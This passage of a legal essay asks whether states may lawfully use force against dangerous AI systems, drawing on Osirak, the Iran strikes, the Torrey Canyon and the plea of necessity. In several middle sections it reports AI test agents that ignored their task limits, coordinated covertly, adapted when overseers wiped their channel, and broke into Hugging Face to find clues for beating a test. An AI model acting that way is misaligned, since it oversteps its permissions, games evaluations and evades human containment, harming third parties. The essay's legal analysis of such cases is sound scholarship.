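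But the description only partly fits the July incident. Johnston's account starts from a decision to use force, which a human may make with a machine's help or leave to the machine. OpenAI's staff decided to run a test, and nobody there decided to attack anyone or authorized the agents to do so.

OpenAI made other decisions that look bad in hindsight. On 27 June an alert led staff to a test in which agents were already using an improvised message board, and the people on call advised that the test could continue. After an outage on 4 July the company fixed the weakness it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that the company missed or failed to act on. These decisions may well have been negligent, but negligence is different from attacking someone. If a dog bites a neighbour after its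 owner ignored warnings that it was dangerous, the owner has to pay, but we wouldn't say the owner attacked the neighbour.

Describing the software as an instrument fits deliberate use much better. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* quotes Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher, as expecting hostile groups to deploy "offensive agent collectives" on purpose. If a government used such a collective against State B's hospitals, that government would be the attacker, and no new legal category would be necessary. Likewise, if criminals stole a copy of the system from the company in State A and used it to kill, the criminals would be the attackers. State B would have no better reason to bomb the company than to bomb a car factory whose cars terrorists had stolen.

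### The software as an agent

AI companies use the word "agent" loosely. State B's lawyers would have to make the stronger claim that the system acts on its own behalf, as a terrorist group does.

Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, state this view in its purest form. They imagine a superintelligence that "wars on behalf of itself" to dominate the world, and they would call direct military action by such a system an act of war. They propose a worldwide peace treaty, partly in the hope that a superintelligence would take account of it when deciding what to do. They focus on preventing such a war and don't analyse Article 51. Their phrase shows that software can sensibly be described as a belligerent, but it doesn't show that the law already treats software as one.

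Article 51 does not specify who can carry out an armed attack, so it leaves open whether software can. Governments that claim self-defence against terrorist groups already accept that an attacker need not be a state. If they are right, State B can question whether an attacker must be human.

One way to test the comparison is to ask whether the agents were organised like an armed group. The usual definition of an armed conflict comes from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia and includes, as *Artificial Intelligence and Armed Conflicts* quotes it, "protracted armed violence between governmental authorities and organized armed groups". In a 2008 judgment about fighting in Macedonia, the tribunal grouped the signs of organisation under five headings. This test determines when the laws of war apply inside a country, so meeting it would not establish an armed attack under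 Article 51, but it is the closest the law comes to describing an armed group. The right-hand column draws on the findings of Wijk and colleagues.

| Sign of organisation | The agents in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Command structure | Coordinators gave out tasks, and one sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, but several shared the role |
| Organised operations | Hundreds switched to the attack within hours, and many specialised in one part of it |
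| Supplies and recruits | They shared tools and login details, and new agents joined as they found the message board |
| Discipline | They used words such as "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" to keep out of each other's way, but sometimes fell into conflict |
| Speaking with one voice | There is no sign that any agent could have negotiated with outsiders for the rest |

The agents met this test fairly well and were better coordinated than many rebel movements. Some recruited agents that had little time left, persuading them to run experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks but help the others. But the group was fragile. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, and activity fell sharply. The investigators suspect that an outside process ended their runs. A system at stage 2 of the standing example, running on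 servers that its developer does not control, would be harder to stop.

But being organised does not make a group armed. The agents stole code and data but did no physical harm, and they had no quarrel with Hugging Face. They were like a student who breaks into a school to learn how the exams are marked, which is burglary rather than war. If the same agents had shut down hospitals for the same reason, the harm would have been grave enough for an armed attack, and the question would be whether such agents can commit one.

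The usual objection, that an AI system has no legal personality, is weaker than it sounds. A legal person can have rights and duties of its own, as a human or a company can. An AI system cannot, so State B cannot sue it, make a treaty with it or demand compensation from it. But Al-Qaeda attacked New York without being a legal entity. The Charter's ban on force, in Article 2(4), does not bind terrorist groups either, yet many governments say that such groups can commit armed attacks. So an attacker need not be capable of breaking Article 2(4).

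It is harder to say whether software can be an attacker at all. Every attacker that governments have so far recognised consisted of people, who could obey a demand to stop, surrender or stand trial. A pack of wolves can also coordinate, choose victims and get round defences, but nobody would call its raid on a village an armed attack.

Those who describe the software as an agent would answer that wolves don't know they are breaking rules. The OpenAI agents discussed the limits of their task at length and decided to ignore them, and one of them objected. This is the incident's best evidence for treating software as an attacker, though a model's written reasoning may not fully explain its actions.

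If an armed attack requires no particular state of mind, as Johnston argues, State B cannot use the agents' awareness of the rules to distinguish them from wolves. If it does require one, State B must prove that a machine had it. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, said in the same AFP report, republished by The Straits Times, that the law had never faced this question about anything that wasn't human, and that courts probably weren't ready to. He was talking about ordinary lawsuits and prosecutions, where a court has months to hear experts, but a government deciding whether to bomb another country would have much less time.

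### The software as a hazard

Under the last description, the system is like a fire or an epidemic. It does harm, and humans may be to blame for letting it start or spread, but there is no attacker.

Descriptions of the feared catastrophe often resemble the Hugging Face intrusion more than a war. A 2025 review, *Extinction of the human species*, describes a highly capable system that changes the Earth's environment on a large scale and wipes out humanity because it is indifferent to human survival. OpenAI similarly calls its agents' actions "unintended" and "a byproduct" of their attempts to solve the tests. The company has an obvious interest in describing them that way, but the outside investigators' account supports it. According to the investigators, the agents were trying to beat the test and targeted Hugging Face only to look for clues.

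The case of Robert Morris is an early precedent for treating runaway software this way. In November 1988 Morris, an American graduate student, released a program that copied itself across the internet much faster than he had intended and disabled thousands of computers. An American court convicted him. Nobody considered the program an offender too, even though Morris had not individually chosen the machines it entered.

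The obvious objection is that a fire doesn't adapt to efforts to contain it, as these agents did. While responding to the July outage, OpenAI's engineers wiped an earlier message board without knowing it existed. According to Axios, the agents found another way to communicate within two days and resumed coordinating even more aggressively. Anyone trying to contain such a system has to think of it as an opponent, and might well ask the army's computer specialists for help.

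This is true, but the skills a state needs to stop a danger do not determine whether the danger is an armed attack. Doctors also have to plan for bacteria that become resistant to drugs, and governments send soldiers to fight forest fires. For an accident at a private company, the hazard description probably fits present law best. It keeps the focus on the company's negligence and State A's duty of due diligence, without inventing an enemy. It also leaves State B with no claim under Article 51, however many people have died.

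### Whom State B could lawfully strike

At stage 2, before the system has done any harm, none of the descriptions helps State B much. If the system is an instrument, State B must show that somebody is about to use it for an attack. If it is a hazard, self-defence does not apply. If it is an agent, State B must show that the system itself is about to attack, and proving that it is identical to a copy that has behaved badly elsewhere is not enough.

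The July incident illustrates why. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, but only about 1,200 used the main message board. The 700 that attacked Hugging Face ran on the same two models as other agents that did not take part. But more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack gathered pace soon joined in. Contact with the attackers seems to have been a much better warning sign than the model an agent ran on. State B would therefore have a stronger case against a silent copy if it could show that the copy was exchanging messages with others planning an attack.

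At stage 3 people are dying, and the descriptions lead to different targets.

- If the system is an instrument, the target is whoever is using it. In the standing example nobody is. State B could try to treat the company as the user because it built and launched the system, but the company's engineers are presumably trying to shut it down, and bombing them would make the danger worse.

- If the system is an agent, the target is the system, wherever it runs. The company's data centre is not a target merely because the system came from there, any more than a terrorist's home town is. State B could strike it only if copies still ran there or depended on it, and if State A would neither act nor consent.

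- If the system is a hazard, there is nobody to defend against. State B can protect its own hospitals and ask State A for access, but it needs some other legal ground before it can use force abroad.

So even the agent description, which in theory favours State B most, gives it less than it probably wants. The description could justify force against software, but the bombs would hit buildings, and a building that houses one rented server may also hold the records of banks and hospitals. Such force is hard to defend as necessary, because the country where the server stands can switch it off, and destroying the building may not stop the attack if the system can copy itself elsewhere in minutes.

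### Copies inside State B

Some of the copies may be running in State B, which can send its own police to disconnect them. It should do so before claiming that only an air strike on State A can save its hospitals.

Suppose investigators find that the copies shutting down State B's hospitals are all on State B's own servers. The International Court of Justice treated Article 51 as irrelevant to the Israeli barrier partly because the threat came from territory Israel controlled. The same reasoning would seem to put State B's emergency outside Article 51, even though a foreign company built the system. State B could reply that copies in State A were sending the instructions, but it would have to prove that.

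The copies in State B may also be shutting down hospitals in State C. If the agent description allows State B to bomb servers in State A, it must in principle allow State C to bomb servers in State B. State B would no doubt object that it had attacked nobody, that the servers' owners knew nothing about the copies, and that its engineers were already removing them, but State A could make the same objections about its own data centre.

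## Osirak and Iran: force against a danger that has not yet arrived

At stage 1 of the standing example, the system is still in the company's data centre and has harmed nobody. Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", which in ordinary English excludes an attack that may happen next year. Governments find this limit hard to accept when they fear a nuclear weapon. Israel destroyed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran in 2025 and 2026. Each time, the attacking states claimed self-defence, partly against a weapon that did not yet exist.

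### The raid on Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor that France was helping Iraq to build near Baghdad. The dead included a French engineer. Five days later Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, told the UN Security Council that the raid was self-defence under Article 51.

1. Iraq considered itself at war with Israel and had refused to sign an armistice since 1948.
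2. Iraq wanted a nuclear bomb. It had plenty of oil, and it had insisted on weapons-grade uranium when its supplier offered a lower grade.
3. Osirak would start running within weeks. Iraq would by then have 36 kilograms of this uranium, enough for one bomb, and the whole project could have given it a nuclear weapons capability by the mid-1980s.
4. Years of diplomacy had failed to stop the project.
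5. Once the reactor was running, bombing it would have spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad and harmed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people.

Blum's deadline was the reactor's start-up, not an Iraqi attack. Iraq would still have had to build a weapon and then decide to use it. But Israel was about to lose the chance to destroy the reactor without exposing a city to radioactive fallout.

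Blum also quoted Humphrey Waldock, by then President of the International Court of Justice. In 1952 Waldock had called it a travesty of the Charter's purposes to make a state "allow its assailant to deliver the first and perhaps fatal blow". This is a good argument against waiting when an assailant is about to strike, but it applies only if there is an assailant.

The other governments were not persuaded. At the UN Security Council's *2282nd Meeting* (1981), Uganda's ambassador, Olara Otunnu, pointed out that even Israel had not called the mere existence of a research centre an armed attack. He could not recall the Council ever accepting a plea of self-defence without a prior armed attack. Spain's ambassador said that the Charter gives no right to preventive action, which would let one state act as "judge, party and policeman" towards another. France asked where the world would end up if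 a state could appoint itself judge of another's intentions while the other was following the rules. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found no breach of it. Ireland told the Council that it found Israel's claim to a right to carry out such an attack again "deeply worrying".

On 19 June the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, with the United States voting in favour. *Resolution 487 (1981)* called the raid a "clear violation" of the Charter, told Israel to refrain from any such acts or threats, and said that Iraq was entitled to redress. It did not impose the sanctions Iraq had wanted.

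The resolution quotes the ban on force but does not mention Article 51, so it doesn't show why Israel's claim failed. Council members gave different reasons. Spain and Uganda argued that there had been no armed attack on Israel. The American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, said her government's judgment rested solely on Israel's failure to exhaust peaceful means. Resolution 487 is therefore strong evidence that this strike was unlawful, but weaker evidence that a state must always wait until it is attacked.

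### Three views of timing

On the strictest view, a state may not use force until an attack has begun. This view follows the text of Article 51 most closely, but it still allows a state to respond before the first shot, because an attack can begin earlier than that. The Israeli lawyer Yoram Dinstein argued that the United States could lawfully have sunk the Japanese fleet on its way to Pearl Harbor in 1941, since Japan had already committed itself to the attack.

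A second view allows force against an imminent attack. Its supporters usually cite the *Caroline* case. In December 1837 a British force crossed from Canada into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat that was supplying rebels against British rule. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, later wrote that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". His formula has become the standard test for a first strike, although the case arose long before the UN Charter and did not really concern a first strike, since the rebels had already started fighting. Otunnu used it against Israel in 1981, arguing that a raid which had taken months to plan and rehearse had plainly left time for deliberation.

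The third view asks whether the victim will have another chance to defend itself. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former chief lawyer at Britain's Foreign Office, published a set of principles on self-defence against non-state actors. He proposed judging imminence by all the circumstances, and listed five:

- the nature and immediacy of the threat;
- the probability of an attack;
- whether the attack would belong to a continuing pattern of armed activity;
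- how much harm it would do;
- whether there will be other opportunities to act effectively with less harm to bystanders.

The attorneys general of Britain and Australia endorsed this list in 2017. Governments probably wanted it because waiting until an attack is hours away may mean not stopping it at all, as when the police know that a terrorist cell is preparing a bombing but will lose track of its members tomorrow. The last opportunity to act is only one of the five factors, however, and Bethlehem still required a reasonable and objective basis for concluding that an armed attack is imminent.

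A preventive strike differs from all three because it destroys a capability before anyone has decided to use it. Governments blur the difference by calling both kinds of strike "pre-emptive", as MIRI's treaty does. It is safer to ignore the label and ask whether anyone has decided to attack. In 2004 a panel advising the UN Secretary-General accepted force against an imminent attack, but said that a state with good arguments for preventive action should take them to the Security Council.

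### The strikes on Iran

Israel began bombing Iran on 13 June 2025. In *Identical letters dated 17 June 2025 from the Permanent Representative of Israel*, Israel's UN ambassador and foreign minister (Danon and Sa'ar 2025) described an "existential and imminent threat" and "the last window of opportunity" to keep Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons. They said Iran had secretly sped up its work on a bomb, that the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its obligations, and that Iran's leaders had repeatedly promised to destroy Israel. They also noted that Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel in 2024. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel faces immediate threat, Operation Rising Lion was last resort*, an Israeli official, Gilad Noam, told the Council that Iran "intended to carry out" the threat.

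On 22 June 2025 the United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. In a letter to the UN Security Council dated 27 June, it claimed collective self-defence of Israel and said its aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium. It did not call an attack imminent, but argued that, given Iran's record, it would be "catastrophically dangerous" to assume that Iran would leave a nuclear weapon unused. This argument comes close to a case for preventive self-defence, because it rests on predicting a future decision to attack from past hostility.

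Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of nuclear talks, and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. In a letter to the UN Security Council dated 10 March 2026, the United States described the new campaign as the latest stage of an existing armed conflict. Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, developed the argument in an April statement, also available as the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026). He wrote that the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence". He argued that Iran's attacks had started a conflict that never ended, so the United States did not need to show a new armed attack before it resumed bombing.

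Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum “Operation Epic Fury and International Law”* rejects this. President Trump himself announced an "Official END" to the war in June 2025. More fundamentally, the existence of a conflict doesn't show who was entitled to use force in it. The fighting between Russia and Ukraine since 2014 did not justify Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. The article adds that both of Iran's missile barrages in 2024 followed Israeli attacks, the first of them on an Iranian government building in Damascus.

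Other governments reacted differently than in 1981. In June 2025 more than twenty Arab and Muslim-majority states condemned Israel's strikes, and Iran told the UN Security Council that "pre-emptive self-defence" was a false pretence for the American strikes. But the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Two G7 members, France and Japan, had called the Osirak raid a violation of international law, and Japan had condemned Israel's first strikes three days before the G7 statement. After the attack of February 2026, Britain, France and Germany called on Iran to negotiate and avoided saying whether the strikes were lawful, while Australia's prime minister supported them as a way to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* warns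 that such responses lend legitimacy to a theory with no limit, since any state might one day develop something threatening. The United States, which had voted for resolution 487, was now one of the attackers and could veto any Security Council condemnation.

Support for Israel in 2025 does not establish that states now accept preventive strikes. Iran had fired missiles at Israel the year before, so a government could support Israel without approving of force against a mere capability. Israel's case against Iraq in 1981 relied on wars from 1948 to 1973. Some of the support in 2025 was also plainly political. Many lawyers were not persuaded by it, and Opinio Juris' *Jus ad Bellum Under Strain* (2025) calls the strikes of June 2025 "manifest violations" of the Charter.

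The Americans' choice of argument is perhaps better evidence. Their strongest public motive was to keep Iran from getting a nuclear bomb, yet their lawyers relied mainly on attacks they said had already happened, presumably because they thought a purely preventive claim would be harder to defend. Just Security quotes the American view of Osirak in 1981 that a state's capacity to injure or even destroy another is not enough by itself to justify defensive force.

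State B cannot borrow the argument from an ongoing conflict, because State A has never attacked it.

### What there is to be imminent

In both nuclear cases, the feared sequence ended with a decision to attack. Iraq would finish its reactor, make a bomb and choose to drop it on Israel. Much of the evidence that Blum and Sa'ar offered was about that decision, which is why they quoted so many threats. At stage 1, the fear is that the company's engineers will finish training the system, it will escape and hospitals will fail, without anyone deciding to attack State B.

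Several things might still be imminent. The training run may be due to finish next Friday, but completing software is not an attack. The system's escape may be close, but at stage 2 an escaped system has not yet harmed anyone. The failure of the hospitals may also be close, but if it would be an accident when it happened, its imminence does not make it an attack.

State B has a stronger case if software itself can be an attacker, because there would then be an attack, and perhaps something like a decision to launch it. But a half-trained system has no plan to attack anyone, or at least none that State B could prove. Force at stage 1 would therefore be preventive, because the event close at hand is only the *creation* of something that might later attack, much as starting up Osirak would have created something that might later have supplied a bomb.

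State B could answer that the missing decision makes its position worse than Israel's. Iraq's leaders might have built a bomb and never used it, for fear of Israeli retaliation, but the threat of retaliation cannot deter an accident. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, the training run would lead to the deaths without any further human choice, so the danger at stage 1 is in one sense closer than the danger from Osirak was.

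Nobody chooses an AI accident, so it is impossible to deter. That gives governments a strong reason to act early, which they can do through regulation, inspection and diplomatic pressure. But this doesn't bring the danger under Article 51, because something nobody chose is hard to call an attack.

### The last training run

Even if State B overcomes this objection and everyone agrees that stage 3 would be an armed attack, the strict view rules out force at stage 1 because no attack has begun. Webster's formula almost certainly does too, since a training run can last for months and State A can send inspectors or cut the power. Only under the last-opportunity view does State B have much chance of justifying force at stage 1.

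Rubinstein states that view forcefully in a footnote. He argues that the right of self-defence cannot require a state to wait until a declared enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because defence would by then be futile. The last effective opportunity comes before the enemy gets the weapon. State B could say the same of a system that will be able to copy itself to thousands of servers. During training, the system depends on one building. After it escapes, State B would have to find and destroy every copy, in many countries, and the system may be better at hiding than people are at searching. Early force would also do less harm to bystanders, which parallels Blum's point about fallout.

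If State B is right about the facts, it is hard to argue that its government should wait. But Rubinstein was writing about a "self-avowedly hostile actor", and State A has threatened nobody. To claim that this is its last opportunity to stop a specific catastrophe, State B must also show that the catastrophe is coming and that this training run is the point of no return, and experts disagree about both.

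In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. MIRI's researchers put the danger from superintelligence far higher, and other researchers think the idea is confused. The survey's combined forecast was a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. AI has advanced a great deal since the 2023 survey, and many respondents would probably answer differently now.

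A 5 per cent chance of killing everyone is an enormous risk, and no government would license a power station that carried it. But the figure covers all the advanced AI that anyone may ever build, and the risk from the system in State A's data centre might be much higher or close to zero. Israel could at least point to enriched uranium and missiles, whose effects physicists broadly agree on, whereas State B would be relying on forecasts about a kind of machine that nobody has yet observed.

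A lawyer for State B might reply that Bethlehem's list includes the scale of the harm, and that even a small probability should be enough when everyone may die. But if a large enough harm could make up for any doubt, every sincerely frightened state could lawfully bomb every laboratory working on powerful AI, and the requirement of a reasonable and objective basis would no longer limit the use of force.

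The disagreement about when the point of no return will come is just as damaging. If it is ten years away, State B has many opportunities left and no need for force. If it has already passed, perhaps because the dangerous methods are public and other companies have them, the strike will kill people without preventing the catastrophe. The argument works only in the period between, and nobody can say when that begins or ends. A frightened government could have called each of the largest training runs so far the last chance to intervene, and would have been wrong each time.

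A state that attacks a nuclear programme as a last chance to stop it may later attack it again. Israel called June 2025 the last window of opportunity, and eight months later it and the United States were bombing Iran again. Their defenders can fairly say that the first strikes set the programme back and so created a new window. After the Osirak raid, though, Iraq built a much larger secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still argue about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq's leaders more determined to get one. If State B destroyed one data centre, the company or a competitor could also start again somewhere harder to find.

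State B's case would be much stronger if the experts agreed on the danger. If State A's own scientists concluded that the run would almost certainly kill people abroad, and its government ordered the run to continue anyway, the government would have knowingly chosen to endanger those people. The run would then look more like an attack in preparation than an accident.

Gary Corn and Eric Jensen, two American law professors, reach a similar conclusion about rivalry between states. They write in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* that China's development of AI is "extremely unlikely" to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They suggest that the United States could instead secretly corrupt the training data of Chinese AI systems. They think this would usually fall short of a use of force, so the United States would not need to claim self-defence. It might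 still be unlawful intervention if the aim was to coerce China. State B could defend slowing a training run this way far more easily than bombing the building, but corrupting the data of a system it already fears might make that system less predictable.

### A proposal to relax imminence

In *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity* (2022), Grimal and Pollard, two lawyers based in Britain, propose allowing force against threats that are not imminent at all. Their paper is about AI as the adviser or commander that decides when a state should defend itself, and the danger in their examples comes from another state. A government that cited them to support a strike at stage 1 would therefore be misusing their work.

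Grimal and Pollard start from the premise that early force is hard to justify as a last resort because so much could change before the threat arrives. A state that acts in 2021 against an attack that may come in 2029 has eight years to try something else. They think that a sufficiently powerful "embodied" AI, meaning one built into a machine that acts in the world, could remove this difficulty. Like a chess engine, it would calculate every possible sequence of moves up to 2029, including the aftermath of any war. If it found that no peaceful option worked and that acting sooner would cause less harm, they think the law should permit it to act. Much of their discussion concerns propaganda and other ways of influencing people, which they see as a means of weakening an adversary long before any fighting.

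They call their position "highly provocative" and accept that lawyers do not generally regard pre-emptive force as lawful now. The comparison with chess is also doubtful, because a chess engine is given the rules and the position of every piece, while a government does not know what its rivals are hiding or what they will decide next year. State A could also run its own machine and get a different answer, which would again raise France's question from 1981 about who is to judge.

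The proposal would be of little use to State B even if states adopted it. Grimal and Pollard relax the rule on how close a grave use of force must be, but they still require that someone is going to use force. Even if State B knew for certain, eight years ahead, that State A's system would escape in 2029 and shut down hospitals in forty countries, that requirement would not be met, because the escape would be an accident.

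## The Torrey Canyon: force against an accident that has no attacker

On 28 March 1967 British aircraft bombed a wrecked oil tanker, the *Torrey Canyon*, to keep its oil off the beaches of Cornwall. The ship flew the Liberian flag and lay outside British territorial waters. Nobody claimed that Liberia, the owners or the crew had attacked Britain. If a state may bomb a foreign ship to limit the damage from an accident, State B might not need to call the failing hospitals an armed attack.

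### Ten days on the reef

The ship had run aground on the Seven Stones reef, between Land's End and the Scilly Isles, on 18 March. According to *International Maritime Conventions Volume III*, it was carrying 119,328 tons of crude oil to Wales. Rares (2017), in *Ships that Changed the Law*, calls the grounding the world's first major oil tanker disaster.

Ministers did not begin by bombing the ship. According to Hansard (1967), the official record of debates, Home Secretary Roy Jenkins told Parliament that they had considered three courses of action.

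1. They could pump the oil into other ships. But the tanker's own pumps no longer worked, and pumping from outside would have taken weeks or months, in rough seas, beside a ship full of explosive gas.
2. They could refloat the ship on the high spring tides and tow it away. A Dutch salvage company tried this, and the navy's chief salvage officer thought it might work. An explosion killed the head of the salvage team, and on 26 March the ship broke in two.
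3. They could set the oil on fire. Bombs might simply release it, however, and an attempt to burn oil floating on the open sea had failed.

The prime minister, Harold Wilson, called the third course, bombing the wreck to burn the oil, "a great gamble" because up to 90,000 more tons might have poured out unburnt. It worked after three days of bombing, with the air force also dropping tanks of aviation fuel to keep the fire going.

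The government seems to have given the law very little thought. BP had suggested setting the ship on fire if nobody could refloat it and if ministers were satisfied about the legal position. Wilson told Parliament on 4 April that ministers, unlike BP, had not concerned themselves with the legal side (Hansard, 1967). He said the reef's position outside British waters had not deterred them from "any action we considered right".

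In its 2001 commentary, *State responsibility*, the International Law Commission records that Britain offered no legal justification. Britain stressed the extreme danger and said that everything else had failed, and no state protested.

This silence is evidence that states thought the bombing acceptable, but they had little reason to complain anyway. Nobody was on board, and the wreck was nearly worthless. France feared for its own coast and sent a mission to learn from the British. Every coastal state could imagine needing to bomb a wreck itself.

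Britain also treated the ship's owner as a company that owed it money, not as an enemy. The Attorney-General told Parliament that by October Britain had secured a £3 million bond in a lawsuit in Singapore, while the owner was asking a New York court to limit its liability to 50 dollars (Hansard, 1967). In 1969 the owner settled with Britain and France for £3 million.

### The 1969 convention

Governments responded to the wreck with the 1969 Intervention Convention, which lets a coastal state take measures on the high seas against a grave and imminent danger of oil pollution from a shipping accident, if major harm is reasonably likely. The state must first consult other affected states, in particular the flag state, unless there is no time. Its measures must be proportionate, and it must pay compensation for damage beyond what was reasonably necessary. A 1973 protocol extended the convention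 to other dangerous substances.

The convention sets out in advance when a state threatened by an oil tanker accident may act alone, roughly as MIRI's treaty would for data centres. But it excludes warships and other government ships on non-commercial service, and it covers only the high seas, so no party agreed to let its neighbours use force against an accident on its own territory.

### A falling satellite and a burning reactor

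On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive fragments over northern Canada. The Soviet Union had not warned Canada. Canada called the satellite's arrival a violation of its sovereignty, searched for the debris with American help and billed the Soviet government about six million Canadian dollars, of which it eventually recovered half. It did not call the event an armed attack, but force could have achieved nothing by then because the satellite had already fallen.

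Chernobyl is a better test because the danger continued. A reactor at the power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986 and released radioactive material for about ten days. The Soviet government announced the accident only on 28 April, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. The situation was close to stage 3, because a source on one state's territory was contaminating much of Europe and that state's government had at first concealed it. Yet no government responded with force. Soviet diplomats asked Swedish and West German experts how to put out burning graphite. Several governments compensated their own farmers, but none brought a legal claim against the Soviet Union.

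No state used force over Chernobyl, but that does not prove that force would have been unlawful. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons, and bombing a burning reactor would have spread the contamination further.

In September 1986, after Chernobyl, governments adopted one convention on early notice of nuclear accidents and another on assistance. Under the assistance convention, foreign helpers come when the affected state asks for them, and that state directs their work on its territory. After the *Torrey Canyon*, by contrast, states had agreed that a threatened state could act by itself. The difference probably depends more on where the danger was than on how serious it was, since Chernobyl was by far the worse accident.

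### The plea of necessity

The International Law Commission treats the *Torrey Canyon* as an example of necessity, although Britain never invoked necessity as a legal argument. Under Article 25 of the articles on state responsibility, a state that breaks an international obligation can escape responsibility on this ground if it meets several conditions at once.

The International Court of Justice read these conditions strictly in a dispute over dams on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams at Gabčíkovo and Nagymaros. In 1989 Hungary stopped work on its share, arguing that the project endangered wildlife, groundwater and Budapest's drinking water. In 1997 the court accepted necessity as part of customary law, but only as an exception, and held that Hungary could not rely on it.

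First, the state must be protecting an *essential interest*. The Court readily accepted that Hungary's concern for the region's natural environment qualified. The interest need not be the state's survival, and it may belong to the international community as a whole. The Commission's commentary cites a Russian decree of 1893 that banned seal hunting in part of the high seas, where no state had jurisdiction, because hunters were about to exterminate the seals.

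A *grave and imminent peril* must threaten that interest. Hungary's scientists had serious doubts about the dams, but the Court held that doubts could not establish a peril and that "mere apprehension" of a possible one was not enough. A report by Hungary's Academy of Sciences had said that reliable predictions would need at least five years of measurements after the Gabčíkovo works were finished.

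The Court said that a distant peril can still be "imminent" if it is already established that the peril is certain and inevitable. This test is more generous than Webster's formula in the *Caroline* correspondence, and it would suit MIRI's argument about superintelligence if the evidence supported MIRI's confidence. But the median researcher in one survey gives a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, which is far below "certain and inevitable". The commentary allows some uncertainty about the future, provided that the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril, and the state making the plea is not the sole judge of whether it does.

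Breaking the obligation must also be the only way to protect the interest. The plea fails if there is a lawful alternative, even one that costs more or is less convenient. The Court thought Hungary could have tipped gravel into the river to protect its bed and purified the water for Budapest. Negotiations that might have changed the project were also still under way. Britain's position in 1967 was much stronger, because it had let the salvage company keep trying until the ship broke up.

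The act must not *seriously impair an essential interest* of the state whose rights it infringes, or of the international community. The Court did not need to decide this point in Hungary's case. The Commission says the protected interest must outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment, not merely in the acting state's opinion. Liberia's interest in a broken ship was slight compared with Britain's interest in protecting the coast of Cornwall.

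Finally, the state must not have *contributed to the situation*. Hungary signed the 1977 treaty after many scientific studies, and in 1989 it asked for the work to go faster only three months before suspending it. The Court concluded that Hungary had helped to bring about whatever necessity existed. According to the Commission, only a substantial contribution defeats the plea.

Even a successful plea excuses the state from its obligation only while the peril lasts, and the state may still have to pay for the damage it caused. Hungary accepted that it would owe compensation in any event. The Commission's reason is that a state protecting itself should not be able to make an innocent country bear the cost.

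### Why it suits an accident

*State responsibility* points out that necessity, unlike self-defence and countermeasures, does not depend on anything the other state has done. State B would not have to prove that anyone intended the deaths, that State A controlled the company, or that software can be an attacker. It could plead necessity even if State A had fully met its duty of due diligence and the system had escaped anyway.

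The plea also avoids the problem of identifying the victim, because no state has to ask for help first. If hospitals are failing in forty countries, a state could plausibly say it is protecting an essential interest of the international community.

Necessity is easy to abuse because a state can plead it without an attacker or a request. Germany relied on it when it occupied Luxembourg and invaded Belgium in 1914, and its chancellor told parliament that necessity knows no law. Under Article 25, the fact that Belgium had threatened nobody would not by itself have defeated Germany's plea. Lawyers therefore wanted a firmer rule against using necessity to excuse wars.

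### The bar on aggression

Under Article 26, neither necessity nor any other excuse in the articles applies to a breach of a *peremptory norm*, a rule so fundamental that states may not depart from it even by agreement. The Commission lists the ban on aggression among the clearly accepted examples.

Under the same doctrine, a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void. If bombing a data centre in a country outside MIRI's agreement would be aggression, the agreement's members could not make it lawful by authorising it among themselves.

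Lawyers disagree about whether the bar on pleading necessity covers all force or only aggression. Roberto Ago, an Italian lawyer who drafted the plea for the Commission in 1980, thought some limited operations on foreign territory might fall outside it. His examples included crossing a border to pursue an armed band and removing a source of trouble that was about to spread across the border. The second example could almost describe an escaped AI system. The Commission did not adopt his view and left the question to those who interpret the Charter.

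Ago's distinction makes sense in small cases. Suppose a forest fire in State A is about to reach a town in State B, and State B's soldiers cross the border and blow up a strip of empty woodland to stop it. It would be odd to class this with an invasion. James Green has also questioned whether the whole ban on force is peremptory.

However, the Commission wrote in 1966 that the Charter's ban on force was a conspicuous example of a peremptory rule, and the Nicaragua judgment quoted that statement. The Commission's later list of peremptory rules names aggression rather than force in general, which supports Ago's position a little, but nobody has claimed that the list is complete.

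A second objection is harder to answer and does not depend on which rules are peremptory. The Charter already sets out when a state may use force in an emergency, and according to the Commission's commentary, the plea of necessity is not meant for conduct that such rules already regulate. If necessity could excuse bombing, the words "if an armed attack occurs" would barely limit the use of force, because a government that had suffered no armed attack could plead necessity instead.

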